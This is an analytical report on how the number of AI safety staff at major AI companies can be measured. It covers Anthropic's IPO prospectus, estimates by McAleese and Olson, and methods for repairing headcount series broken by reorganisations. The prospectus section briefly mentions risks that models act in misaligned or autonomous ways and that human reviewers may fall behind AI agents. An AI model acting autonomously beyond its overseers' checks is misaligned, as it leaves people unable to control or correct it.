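Microsoft has published two totals for its responsible AI community, but the governance and staff section of its 2025 report, where a reader would look for a third, describes the community in detail without giving its size. The equivalent section in the 2026 report also omits it. Both emphasize activity more than headcount. For example, the AI Red Team carried out 67 operations in 2024 and more than 100 in 2025, and over 80 employees from more than 30 teams helped rewrite the Responsible AI Standard.

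These figures are evidence that the work continued, but they can't extend the series of staff counts, because more reviews could mean more reviewers, quicker reviews or more products. The groups have also changed. In the 2025 report Microsoft distinguishes a "Governance Community", made up of the office, senior executives, division leads and Champions, from a wider community that also includes the AI Red Team and Microsoft Research. Readers could compare a new total with the 400 only if Microsoft said which community it covered.

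## Anthropic's safety teams and its stock-market prospectus

It is hard to say who works on safety at Anthropic, even when no team closes or changes its name. Anthropic (2026) calls itself "an AI safety and research company", and anyone who takes that literally could count all its employees as safety staff, including those who sell its Claude models. Microsoft, by contrast, had to decide which of its employees worked on responsible AI.

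In October 2026 Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public, which required it to publish far more about its staff and spending than a private company has to.

### The teams that do safety work

Anthropic presents several teams as doing safety work. The Alignment team, where Jan Leike works, and the Interpretability team do the research their names suggest. Safeguards writes and enforces the rules on how customers may use Claude and builds filters against misuse. Other companies would call much of this work trust and safety. The Frontier Red Team tests models for dangerous abilities such as hacking, and Societal Impacts studies how people use AI and how it affects them.

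In March 2026 Anthropic combined the last two teams with its economic research team in a new unit, the Anthropic Institute, under Jack Clark, one of its founders. The three teams kept their own subjects, so the change was mainly organisational. But a count of safety staff that includes the whole institute will now include economists, and one that excludes it as a policy unit will miss people who test models for catastrophic risks.

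Anthropic calls itself a safety company, but none of these five team names includes the word "safety". A count of units with that word in their names would leave out all five, as it left out OpenAI's Model Behavior team.

The work of Safeguards is especially hard to classify. According to *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026), Anthropic disclosed that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers who were breaking its policies or terms of service. Some outside experts told Axios they believed that much of this revenue came from distillation, in which someone sends a model enormous numbers of questions and uses the answers to train another model. An investigator who closes such an account is protecting Anthropic's business from a competitor, but may also use the same tools to look for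 someone who wants help with a weapon.

### What investors learn about staff

A company that wants to list its shares in the United States files a Form S-1 registration statement, which contains a prospectus for investors. Securities rules require the company to disclose how many people it employs, if that matters to understanding the business, along with any workforce measures it focuses on. Anthropic could have decided that the number of safety staff was such a measure, but no rule names it as one.

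Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). This headcount is consistent with Anthropic's revenue. At $6.6 million per employee, 5,300 people would bring in about $35 billion a year. Revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, based on the quarterly figures in Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). That leaves about $1.7 billion for the last quarter of 2025, which is plausible after $1.4 billion in the quarter before.

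The filing probably gives no separate figure for safety staff or safety spending. Neither EconoTimes nor Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, reports one, though both articles cover the main expenses. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading by a writer who follows AI safety, lists ten main takeaways, none about the number of safety staff. Such a figure would have been newsworthy, but reporters could have missed it in a document this long.

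Investors learn much more about who controls the company. On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic says that being a public benefit corporation is consistent with its "commitment to artificial intelligence (“AI”) safety and responsibility". Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people the company affects and a stated public purpose. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial stake, can elect a majority of the board. The seven founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters.

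These arrangements affect who chooses the directors, and only indirectly who can hold back a model. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", and that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long term. It doesn't include the word "safe", whose removal from OpenAI's mission drew much attention. Anthropic kept both the purpose and the line about its commitment to safety in its *S-1/A-3*, the third amendment, which it filed before its shares began trading. As with OpenAI's tax returns, the wording doesn't show how many safety staff the company has.

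The prospectus also lists safety problems as a risk to the business. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*, counted 18 risks in the prospectus's summary. One is that the company's models might act in ways that are "unintended, misaligned, or autonomous". Franzen noted a warning that human reviewers may not keep up with the speed and complexity of AI agents. If so, the number of reviewers would be a poor measure of how much of the agents' work people check.

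Readers disagreed about how frank Anthropic had been in the prospectus. Fried wrote that the company "wants every investor to know that its product poses existential risks to humanity." Mowshowitz found that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated alignment mostly as an ordinary problem. He thought it was playing down both the danger and its willingness to "pay real costs for safety". Fried was probably comparing the prospectus with those of other companies, while Mowshowitz was probably comparing it with what Anthropic had written elsewhere. If Mowshowitz is right, investors who relied on the prospectus would underestimate how much safety work might cost them.

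Anthropic also grouped safety with other research in its presentation to investors. Its website for the share sale has a promotional video divided into 11 chapters, one of which is called "Frontier and safety research". An investor could reasonably conclude from this title that the company does both, but could not tell how much of each.

### Why research spending does not reveal safety spending

American accounting rules require companies to disclose what they spend on research and development. The rules define research as a planned search for new knowledge, and development as turning knowledge into a new or better product. Neither definition depends on whether the work makes the product safer, so an experiment on deceptive models and a project to make Claude write code faster can go into the same total.

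Research and development expense also leaves out some safety work. Closing the accounts of people who misuse a service, for example, is usually part of running the service. The figure is therefore both too broad and too narrow a measure of safety spending.

A company's research and development expense can rise even as its spending on alignment research falls. Suppose a company spends $900 million on training new models and $100 million on alignment research, then spends $2.7 billion on training and $80 million on alignment the next year. Its research and development expense has nearly tripled, from $1 billion to $2.78 billion, while its alignment spending has fallen by a fifth.

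Press coverage of Anthropic's accounts mostly divides expenses by what the money bought. The table uses Franzen's figures for the first half of 2026. The last row is the rest of the roughly $17 billion in operating expenses. The third column is an inference from the kinds of work involved.

| Expense | Amount | Safety work it might include |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and infrastructure | $8.95 billion | Alignment experiments, tests of new models, and filters that run while customers use Claude |
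| Personnel | $3.15 billion | The pay of safety staff |
| Sales, marketing and partnerships | $3.17 billion | Probably very little |
| Everything else | About $1.7 billion | Perhaps fees to outside testers |

Computing was nearly three times as expensive as personnel. Without changing its headcount, a company could therefore greatly increase its safety effort by giving the same researchers more chips, or reduce it by taking chips away, as OpenAI's Superalignment team complained.

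Even a separate figure for safety staff's pay would be hard to interpret. Anthropic's personnel expenses rose by 486% in a year, according to EconoTimes, and payment in shares accounted for $1.9 billion of the increase, or nearly three-quarters. Anthropic linked the rise to its growing headcount. But a new award of the same number of shares is also recorded as a larger expense when the shares are worth more, so the company could report higher spending on safety staff without employing more of them.

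Some of the money may pay for safety work done by people outside the company. Anthropic has agreements with outside organisations that evaluate its models, and Franzen reported that some of these agreements expose it to unlimited liability for certain claims. The evaluators are not among the 5,300. Anthropic also recorded $2.0 billion of non-cash charges in the third quarter for a programme that matches employees' donations. If some of those donations go to AI safety charities, they will pay for researchers who would not appear in any count of Anthropic's staff.

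It is also hard to divide the cost of a single training run between safety and other work. Suppose a run costs $200 million and produces a model that is both better at programming and less likely to deceive its users, and that $5 million of that went to examples and tests aimed at deception. An accountant could record $5 million as safety spending, because the company would have paid the rest anyway. Someone else could split the cost equally and record $100 million. A manager who believes that the company builds models in order to make AI safe could record all $200 million.

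### Everyone, or only the named teams

The same disagreement applies to counts of staff. On the broadest reading, all 5,300 Anthropic employees serve safety. The company's safety staff would then have grown more than fivefold in 21 months and would be more than a dozen times the size of Microsoft's responsible AI community of about 400. Salespeople would count too, and the safety share of the workforce would be 100% regardless of what work employees did.

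The narrowest reading includes only members of the named teams. Anthropic's prospectus doesn't appear to give their number, but press estimates suggest an upper limit. Olson estimated roughly that the people working to make AI safe would fit on a single transatlantic flight. Even if Anthropic's safety staff filled a 400-seat airliner, they would be less than 8% of the company's workforce.

The true task count lies somewhere between these readings. If 300 people (an invented figure) work full time in the named teams and the other 5,000 spend an average share *s* of their time on safety, the task count is 300 + 5,000*s*.

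| Average share of time outside the named teams | Task count (FTE) | Share of the workforce |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 6% |
| 2% | 400 | 8% |
| 10% | 800 | 15% |
| 50% | 2,800 | 53% |
| All of it | 5,300 | 100% |

Each percentage point adds 50 FTE, so an average of 6%, or about two and a half hours in a 40-hour week, would add as much as all the named teams together. The amount of safety work that engineers do elsewhere in the company is a larger uncertainty than whether those teams have 250 or 350 people, and only Anthropic could estimate it.

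Fast growth can also reduce the share of employees who work on safety, without any reorganisation for newspapers to report. If 15% of Anthropic's 940 employees had been in safety teams at the end of 2024, that would have been 141 people. To keep the same share, the teams would have needed 795 people by September 2026. They could have doubled to 282 and still fallen to about 5% of the company.

### The case for intertwined work, and its critics

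Anthropic has a serious argument for not sharply separating safety work from commercial work. It has long said that researchers need access to the most capable models to study their dangers, because some problems may not appear in weaker ones. Building those models costs billions of dollars, which the company raises from investors and customers. Training can also serve safety and commercial purposes at once, as when a model learns to follow instructions.

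The link between the two kinds of work may grow stronger as AI does more of the research. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's main business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. In its first amendment to the filing, quoted by Rijo, the company wrote that it may "imminently" meet its safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", which would trigger extra safety rules. Its engineers are trying to build an ability that its safety staff have to measure and contain. Leike has long wanted to automate alignment research, which depends on much the same ability. One experiment could therefore be part of the business plan, the research on the risks of that plan, and the work to make later models safe.

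Critics can accept all of this and still object to the conclusion that everyone at Anthropic works on safety. If selling Claude counts as safety work because the revenue pays for alignment research, then so does selling advertisements at Google, which helps pay for DeepMind's alignment team. Staff figures also can't test the claim. If every job at Anthropic is safety work, the company could close its Alignment team, move the researchers to sales and report the same number of safety staff as before.

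Anthropic's identity as a safety-focused company doesn't settle which of its employees do safety work either. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) quoted the chief executive, Dario Amodei, saying at the stock-market launch that "an obsession with safety and public benefit" had been in Anthropic's DNA from the start. Critics told NPR that the listing would test whether the company still put safety ahead of commercial success. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, described an acrimonious split between Anthropic and the safety movement that had helped to create it. She also reported a clash inside the company between people hoping to profit from the listing and effective altruists, who belong to a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and many of whom worry about AI. Employees' motives are a poor way to classify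 their work, though, because someone who joined for the shares may be excellent at testing dangerous models and a committed altruist may work on billing software.

Anthropic has made narrower distinctions before. In a 2023 statement of its views on AI safety, it divided its technical research into three kinds: making models generally more capable, developing ways to train them to be helpful, honest and harmless, and finding out whether those methods work. The first is mostly ordinary model development. Safety and capability are hardest to separate in the second. The third is much closer to what most people mean by safety research.

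The company could publish the staff time and computing power it gives to each kind, with the doubtful cases in the middle category. Outsiders could then see whether the first kind was growing faster than the third, without anyone having to decide whether a particular engineer is "really" a safety researcher. Anthropic would still control the categories and could move projects between them, so it would also have to disclose any moves. As a listed company it will now file annual reports, which normally include the total number of employees, so outsiders should at least have a regular total for calculating shares of staff.

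## Published estimates of safety staff and why they disagree

In September 2025 Stephen McAleese, who had tried once before to measure the AI safety field, estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 15 full-time technical safety staff. Six months later, a figure of about 200 was circulating alongside a newspaper column by Parmy Olson. Neither number came from OpenAI, and they almost certainly cover different groups of people, so the thirteenfold difference is poor evidence that OpenAI's safety staff grew.

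### Olson's count of four companies

According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's online summary of Olson's column, she counted about 373 people working full time on making models safe at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. That was 3.4% of the four companies' combined staff of more than 11,000. Mentat describes her counting method as undisclosed.

Only a partial breakdown by company is available. Mentat gives about 200 people for OpenAI and two or three for xAI, but no figures for Google DeepMind or Anthropic. It is unclear whether the OpenAI and xAI figures come from Olson's tally or from other coverage. If they are from her tally, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had about 170 safety staff between them.

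Olson's count for DeepMind and Anthropic seems low. In March 2026 DeepMind still had its responsibility team of about 90 people. If Olson included that team, her count leaves only about 80 people for DeepMind's alignment researchers and everyone at Anthropic who worked on safety. She may have left the responsibility team out or used a strict definition of safety staff at Anthropic.

If her total included those 90 people, the same method would give about 283 people after Google moved the team to Global Affairs. Their share of the workforce would drop from 3.4% to 2.6%, assuming the workforce stayed the same size.

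The total workforce is also a doubtful basis for a percentage. Evans (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had 4,500 employees in March and planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year. Two hundred safety staff would be 4.4% of the first number and 2.5% of the second. Many of the new employees were going to be salespeople. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) found that sales and related work made up 28% of OpenAI's open roles and 31% of Anthropic's. Dividing by research and engineering staff would be a better way to compare safety work with the effort to build stronger models.

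Olson's main point does not depend on a precise count. If she missed half of the full-time safety staff, the true share would still be under 7%. It would be much higher only if there were a great deal of embedded safety work, which a count of full-time specialists leaves out.

### The evidence on xAI

The figure for xAI is the smallest and probably the most reliable, because an insider can easily count so small a team. The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* cited two people who said that the company's AI safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. The team's job was to prevent major harms, such as someone using xAI's chatbot to build cyberweapons. Similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals had dozens of people.

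The Post's figure covers only that team. X, Musk's social network, had its own safety teams, which repeatedly warned managers that its AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities. Including those teams would raise the count, but much of the increase would be staff who work on content moderation.

*X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reported that xAI reorganised in February 2026 while it was losing senior staff, including two cofounders. Musk posted the new organisation chart, which showed no safety team, according to *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?*, an anonymous repost of a news article. But a chart of a whole company might well omit a team of three. By July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts grade AI developers, had found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI.

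All of this suggests that xAI had very few safety staff, but it does not provide a series of headcounts over time. Recording three people for 2025, zero for February 2026 and zero for July would mean treating a missing box on a chart and a lack of evidence as headcounts.

### How McAleese reached 15 and 30

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) lists 70 organisations that do technical AI safety research and estimates the number of full-time equivalent staff (FTE) at each. The estimates are 15 for OpenAI, 30 for Google DeepMind, 40 for Anthropic and 5 for a Meta group working on the safety of superintelligence. xAI and Microsoft are not on this list. A second list, for policy, governance and advocacy, adds 10 FTE each for OpenAI and DeepMind, which brings OpenAI's total to 25, and has no entry for Anthropic.

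McAleese looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn profiles and published work, and made "an intuitive guess". One reader was surprised by how few technical safety researchers he had found at Anthropic and DeepMind. McAleese replied that he had relied partly on research agendas and outputs, such as DeepMind's safety agenda, and had included teams working full time on technical safety or on interpretability. He accepted that he might be underestimating companies that were growing fast, and that large numbers of people who sometimes work on safety could add many FTE to a company's real total. Another reader thought DeepMind's safety team already had more than 40 people, at least a third more than his figure.

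McAleese's data can't show how any one company's staff changed, because he applied each organisation's current figure to every year since it was founded. He explained this after agreeing with a reader that his estimate for the whole field in 2015, about 50 FTE, was too high. His data therefore gives OpenAI 15 technical safety staff in every year from 2016. But Superalignment alone had about 25 members left when it closed in 2024, and Daniel Kokotajlo estimated to Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's safety staff had fallen from about 30 people to about 16.

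This also affects his finding that technical safety staff grew by 21% a year. His model holds each organisation's staff count constant, so the growth comes entirely from organisations opening and closing. If a company doubled its alignment team, his estimates for all its earlier years would rise too.

Another reader noted that McAleese's 2022 version of the post put the field at fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, while the new version put it at more than 100 for the same year. The reader suspected that each revision added people the last one had missed, so the true number for 2025 might be 50% to 100% higher than his estimate. McAleese answered that he had added organisations and changed the model, which had previously assumed that each organisation started with one person and grew steadily to its current size. Both explanations are probably partly right, since adding an organisation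 that had existed for years also adds people the earlier version had missed.

### Why OpenAI has 15 safety staff or 200

The unit of counting explains little of the gap, because both estimates are meant to cover people who work on safety full time. The table shows how much of the gap other differences can explain when McAleese's figure is adjusted generously for them.

| Adjustment | Safety staff at OpenAI |
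|---|---|
| McAleese's technical estimate | 15 |
| Doubled, in case he missed half of them | 30 |
| With his 10 governance staff added | 40 |
| With six months of fast growth | About 59 |
| Still missing from 200 | About 141 |

The growth rate of roughly 47% in six months comes from OpenAI's plan to expand from 4,500 to 8,000 people in about nine months. There is no sign that its safety teams grew that fast. Adjusting for the dates alone would add only about seven people to the original 15.

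Most of the gap must therefore come from different definitions of safety work or from a mistake in one of the figures. A broader definition could easily add many people, because OpenAI employs staff who write rules for sensitive subjects, build filters and investigate misuse, and few of them would appear in a search for alignment research. The Post's figure of "dozens", for teams that prevent major harms, falls between the two estimates, which is consistent with the 15 covering a narrow field and the 200 a very wide one.

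McAleese's figure for OpenAI may also be too low by his own definition. He counted organisations that test models for dangerous abilities as technical safety organisations, including the nonprofit METR, which he lists at 31 FTE, compared with 15 for OpenAI. If such testing counts at METR, it should also count at OpenAI, where the Preparedness team was doing it. Fifteen is a low total for that team and the alignment researchers combined. His method probably works better for nonprofits, which can list their whole staff on a web page, than for companies with thousands of employees.

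If different definitions alone explained the gap between the estimates for OpenAI, the other companies should show a similar gap. For DeepMind and Anthropic together, McAleese estimated 70 technical FTE, while subtracting OpenAI's 200 from Olson's total leaves about 170, or 2.4 times as many. For OpenAI the ratio is 13. OpenAI may have unusually many safety staff outside research. The 200 may also come from a source with a broader definition than Olson used for the other companies, in which case it can't be subtracted from her total and the 170 is wrong too.

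An outsider can't settle this without knowing which units the 200 people belonged to, when they were counted, and who counted them. The 15 has the same problem, because McAleese did not publish a list of names or teams for each company. Until someone publishes these details, neither figure is a good baseline for measuring changes in the size of OpenAI's safety staff.

### Staff totals and job postings

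Renaming a team does not change a company's total headcount, so Epoch AI's headcount figures are a sound denominator for the share of staff who work on safety. But they don't show when teams merge if everyone stays at the company.

Job postings are more detailed. Denain and Hutcheson sorted the open roles at leading companies in early March 2026 and found that research made up 12% of them at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI, but they gave no share for safety. They warned that postings describe the people a company wants to hire rather than its current staff, and that one advertisement for a research engineer might lead to ten hires, one or none.

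The numbers of postings are small. OpenAI had 21 open roles in chip development, which Denain and Hutcheson put at 3% of its listings, so it was advertising about 700 jobs, roughly 50 of them in research. If five of those 50 were for alignment researchers, filling two would cut alignment's share of research postings from 10% to about 6%, even though the company would have more alignment researchers than before. Conversely, if eight safety researchers quit and the company advertised for eight replacements, safety's share of postings would rise while the company had fewer safety researchers.

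A search for "safety" in job titles would miss a team that had lost the word in a merger. A researcher could use Epoch AI's daily archive of job postings to find the day a team's old name disappeared, then compare the duties listed before and after. If the new postings listed the same tests and skills, it is more likely that only the name changed. This would work only for teams that were hiring at the time.

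### Authors' names and professional profiles

Counting the people who write safety papers roughly gives a contributor count for published research. An outsider could narrow the count by requiring, for example, at least two safety papers in 12 months, but that would exclude a researcher who spent the whole year on one difficult project.

Papers usually list an author's employer but not their team, so renaming a team doesn't directly change a count based on authorship. Moving researchers to a product group can still lower the count a lot, because they may keep testing models but stop publishing. Someone relying on authorship would then see a decline in safety research, and would date it wrongly because papers come out months after the work.

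McAleese's method relied partly on professional profiles, such as those on LinkedIn, which cover people who never publish. But employees write their own job descriptions, and many at AI companies have general titles, such as "member of technical staff", that don't mention safety. A search for "safety" would miss an alignment researcher with such a title but include someone who handles fraud and lists "trust and safety".

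People also update their profiles at different times. Suppose a company merges a safety team of 20 into its product department on 1 January, and five members update their profiles in each of the next four quarters. A researcher who searched for the old team name at the end of each quarter would find 15 people, then ten, five and none. This would look like a year of steady resignations, even though nobody had left. To avoid this mistake, the researcher would have to record names and check whether each person still worked for the company.

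### What companies tell the Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the Safety Index, also surveys companies. The survey had nine questions on safety practices, frameworks and teams in both the July 2026 edition and the previous one, *AI Safety Index* (2025). Few others regularly ask several developers about their safety teams in a common format.

The companies that answered changed between the two surveys. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Chinese company Z.ai completed both, while xAI answered only in 2025 and Meta only in 2026. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral also did not respond in 2026. Any staff total based on the responses would therefore gain Meta's staff and lose xAI's in 2026, even if neither company's staffing had changed.

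The grades can't substitute for a staff count, because none of the 37 indicators behind the 2026 grades is the number of safety staff. One indicator does cover technical safety research, and another covers whether a company took part in the survey. In the 2025 edition, xAI ranked fourth of eight companies, although according to the Post its safety team had no more than three members for most of that year. It fell to seventh of nine in 2026. Its weak safety staffing may have contributed, but the panel of graders had also changed, the institute had added two indicators, and xAI had stopped answering questions.

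Renaming a team can distort the survey answers because each company decides which of its units to describe as safety teams. The institute stopped collecting evidence for its last two editions on 8 November 2025 and 3 June 2026, both before OpenAI put Safety Systems under its research department and Google decided to move its responsibility team. Those changes could first affect the answers in the next edition.

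### Which estimates can be compared over time

A fair comparison between two dates has to use the same rule for who counts as safety staff at both, and that rule has to cover people who changed teams without changing their work. Few of the published figures meet even the first requirement. Kokotajlo's two numbers do, because he gave both with the same group in mind, but they depend on his memory and his contacts at the company. Microsoft's totals for 2023 and 2024 also describe the same community, but existing employees can join it, so the total can grow without new hires.

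| Measure | Can it be compared over time? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Olson's 373 at four companies, March 2026 | No | There is one date, and the method is undisclosed |
| McAleese's figures for single companies, 2025 | No | He applied the current figure to every earlier year |
| McAleese's totals for the field, 2022 and 2025 | Only roughly | He added organisations between the two versions |
| Kokotajlo's 30 and 16 at OpenAI, 2024 | Yes, with each other | The same person estimated both, from memory |
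| Microsoft's 350 and 400, 2023 and 2024 | Yes, as a contributor count | The time that part-time contributors give is unknown |
| Google's 90-person responsibility team, 2026 | No | It is one team at one date |
| xAI's two or three people, 2025 | No | The later evidence contains no number |
| Epoch AI's total staff figures | Yes, for total staff only | They do not separate safety staff |
| Epoch AI's archive of job postings | Yes, for hiring | The search has to follow duties, not team names |
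| Authors of safety papers | With care | People who move to product groups may stop publishing |
| Professional profiles | Only if the researcher tracks named people | Members update their profiles at different times |
| Safety Index survey answers, 2025 and 2026 | Only for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Z.ai | The other companies answered once or not at all |

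## How to repair a headcount series broken by reorganisations

Few published figures for safety staff can be compared over time, but some broken series can be repaired. A company can make most of the repairs from its own personnel records. An outsider can usually repair only part of a series, but can calculate the remaining uncertainty. Most of the method comes from the rules that accountants, health statisticians and the officials who count researchers use for similar breaks.

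### The method in six steps

1. Fix a definition of safety work and keep it for the whole series, even if the company changes its own. Decide the doubtful cases in advance, such as fraud investigators, and set the smallest share of a person's time that counts.
2. Log each reorganisation, with its date, the units involved, their sizes before and after, the source, and any denial by the company.
3. Trace the people who moved, or the tasks they used to do.
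4. Recount the staff at one date on both the old basis and the new one.
5. Join the two series by multiplying the older figures by the ratio between the two counts at that date.
6. Report the lowest and highest figures the evidence allows wherever some people remain untraced.

Tracing people and tracing tasks, the two methods in step 3, can give different results. Suppose ten members of a safety team stop doing safety work after a merger, and five product engineers take over their tests full time. Tracing only the ten people shows a loss of ten full-time equivalents (FTE), while tracing the tests shows a loss of five. Tracing tasks measures effort better, but outsiders can find names more easily than they can find out who now runs a particular test.

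### A worked example

A hypothetical company has 1,000 employees in year 1. It has two safety teams, one of 40 people and one of 60, and another 30 employees outside those teams occasionally do safety work.

By year 2 the company has 1,500 employees and 40 occasional contributors. The first team has hired ten people and now has 50. The second team has joined the product department, where 20 of its members still work on safety full time, 30 spend half their time on it, and ten no longer work on it. The task count in the table excludes the occasional contributors' hours.

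| Measure | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change | Share of staff, year 1 | Share of staff, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team count | 40 + 60 = 100 | 50 | −50% | 10% | 3.3% |
| Task count (FTE) | 40 + 60 = 100 | 50 + 20 + 15 = 85 | −15% | 10% | 5.7% |
| Contributor count | 100 + 30 = 130 | 50 + 20 + 30 + 40 = 140 | +8% | 13% | 9.3% |

Leaving out occasional contributors' hours makes little difference. If each gave 5% of their time, they would add 1.5 FTE in year 1 and 2 FTE in year 2, and the task count would still fall by about 14%.

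The worst mistake would be to compare figures from different rows. The company could compare its team count of 100 in year 1 with its contributor count of 140 in year 2 and announce that its safety staff had grown by 40%. That growth figure would be false, even though both counts are correct, because they measure different groups. A critic could make the same mistake in the other direction by comparing the 130 contributors in year 1 with the team of 50 in year 2, which gives a fall of 62%.

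The shares fall in every row because the company grew by half. It would have needed 150 FTE in year 2 to keep the task count at 10% of its staff. The company could therefore truthfully report that more people than ever contributed to safety, even though safety's share of the workforce shrank.

### When nobody knows where the people went

Suppose an outsider knows the size of both teams in year 1 and of the first team in year 2, but not how much safety work the 60 people who joined the product department still do. If all of them stopped doing safety work, the task count in year 2 is 50. If all of them continued full time, it is 110. The year 1 figure of 100 lies between the two, so the outsider can't tell whether the amount of safety work rose or fell.

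The outsider can still tell that safety's share of the workforce fell, whatever happened to the 60. Even 110 FTE would be only 7.3% of 1,500 employees, down from 10% the year before.

Each person the outsider traces narrows the range by one FTE. If the outsider finds that ten of the 60 left for competitors, the highest possible figure drops to 100. Finding one more who now spends only half their time on safety lowers it to 99.5, which is enough to show that the task count fell. To show that it rose, the outsider would have to find more than 50 FTE of continuing work among the 60. It therefore makes sense to look first for people who left, who often announce their new jobs.

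These limits assume that nobody else in the company took up a substantial amount of safety work, since that could push the true figure above 110. They also assume that the first team's ten extra members were new to safety work. If those ten had come from the second team, the highest possible figure would be 100, because 110 would count them twice.

An outsider should also avoid reporting the midpoint as an estimate. The midpoint here is 80, which is close to the true figure of 85 only by chance.

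### Joining an older series with a link factor

A link factor, *k*, is the ratio of the new measure to the old at a date when both are known:

*k* = new measure ÷ old measure

In year 1 the example company had 130 contributors and a team count of 100, so *k* is 130 ÷ 100 = 1.3. Suppose the only figure for year 0 is a team count of 80. Multiplying 80 by 1.3 gives an estimated 104 contributors. The joined series of contributors is then 104, 130, 140.

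The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, an international guide to research and development statistics, advises statisticians to tell users about any known break in a series and, where possible, to estimate its effect or link the old and new figures, a method it calls chain linking.

The estimate for year 0 is accurate only if the ratio was the same that year. Perhaps the company had fewer occasional contributors then because it had not yet started a scheme like Microsoft's Responsible AI Champions. If the true ratio was 1.1, there were 88 contributors, and the estimate of 104 is 16 people, or 18%, too high.

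The error also distorts growth. The joined series shows the number of contributors rising by 25% from year 0 to year 1, when it rose by 48%. The 25% is the growth of the safety teams, from 80 to 100. Scaling by a single link factor always preserves the old series' growth rate, so the joined series can't show whether the number of contributors outside the teams was growing faster.

A company should do its double count shortly before a reorganisation, because reorganising can change the ratio of contributors to team members. In year 2, after the merger, the ratio was 140 ÷ 50, or 2.8. The merger had raised it by taking 60 people out of the team count while most of them remained contributors. Applied to year 0, this ratio would give 224 contributors, more than twice the estimate based on year 1. If the company has reason to think that the earlier ratio was between 1.1 and 1.3, it should report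 88 to 104 contributors for year 0 instead of a single number.

### What accountants do after a reorganisation

Listed companies often report results separately for different parts of the business, called segments. A reorganisation can move products or departments from one segment to another, so this year's figures are no longer comparable with last year's.

The IFRS Foundation's international accounting standard *IFRS 8 Operating Segments* addresses this problem by requiring a company that changes its segments to restate the figures for earlier periods to fit the new structure. The company can skip this only if the information is not available and would cost too much to produce. It must then show the current year on both the old and the new basis, subject to the same exception. Either way, it must disclose whether it has restated the earlier figures.

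The American rule, ASC 280, is much the same. Deloitte's *Restatement of Segment Data Because of Changes in Reportable Segments* quotes the US standard-setter's reason for it, which is that changes in segments "interrupt trends" that users of accounts need. The standard-setter has since replaced the word "restate" with "recast", because accountants also use "restatement" for correcting an error. The distinction would also be useful for counts of safety staff, since a company can recast its old figures without implying that they were wrong.

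Copying the segment rules exactly would make the example company's figures comparable but misleading, because they would track the surviving team rather than the safety work. The company's new structure has one safety team and a product department that includes the former second team. Recasting year 1 to match would move that team's 60 people into the product department's year 1 figures. The safety team would then show a 25% rise, from 40 people to 50, in a year when the task count fell by 15%.

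IFRS 8 reduces this problem for financial figures by requiring companies to reconcile segment totals with company-wide totals. A similar reconciliation for staff would show that 60 people had been added to the product department's year 1 figure, but not how many of them worked on safety, so the worked example also needs a task count.

Accounting rules do not require companies to report on safety teams. IFRS 8 covers segments, which are parts of a business that may earn revenue, and excludes functional departments that earn none or only incidental amounts. The rules also follow the company's own structure, whereas a safety count needs a definition that stays the same when the structure changes.

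The American rule is weaker when a company changes only how it measures a segment's profit. The company must disclose the change and its effect, but recasting earlier years to make the figures comparable is preferred but not required. Safety counts would need a stricter rule, because a new definition of safety can change the total as much as a merger can.

ASC 280 also allows for cases where a fundamental reorganisation makes recasting too difficult and expensive, though Deloitte expects these to be unusual. But readers of safety headcounts most need comparable figures after the largest reorganisations. A company planning one could avoid the difficulty by recording beforehand what each person works on.

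### What statisticians do when causes of death change

Health statisticians have used link factors for decades. Countries record causes of death with the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), a list of codes that the World Health Organization periodically revises. A revision can move thousands of deaths from one cause to another without any change in how people died.

The United States switched from the ninth to the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases in 1999. To measure the effect, Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, compared the codes assigned under each revision to about 1.85 million deaths from 1996, or 80% of that year's total. For each cause, they divided the number of deaths under the new revision by the number under the old. The result, called a comparability ratio, works as a link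 factor.

Influenza and pneumonia had one of the largest breaks. Recorded deaths fell by 30.7%, from 91,871 in 1998 to 63,686 in 1999, mostly because under the new rules statisticians more often treated pneumonia as a consequence of another illness and recorded that illness as the cause of death. Multiplying the 1998 figure by the comparability ratio of 0.6982 gives 64,144, so deaths fell by only 0.7% when measured on the same basis.

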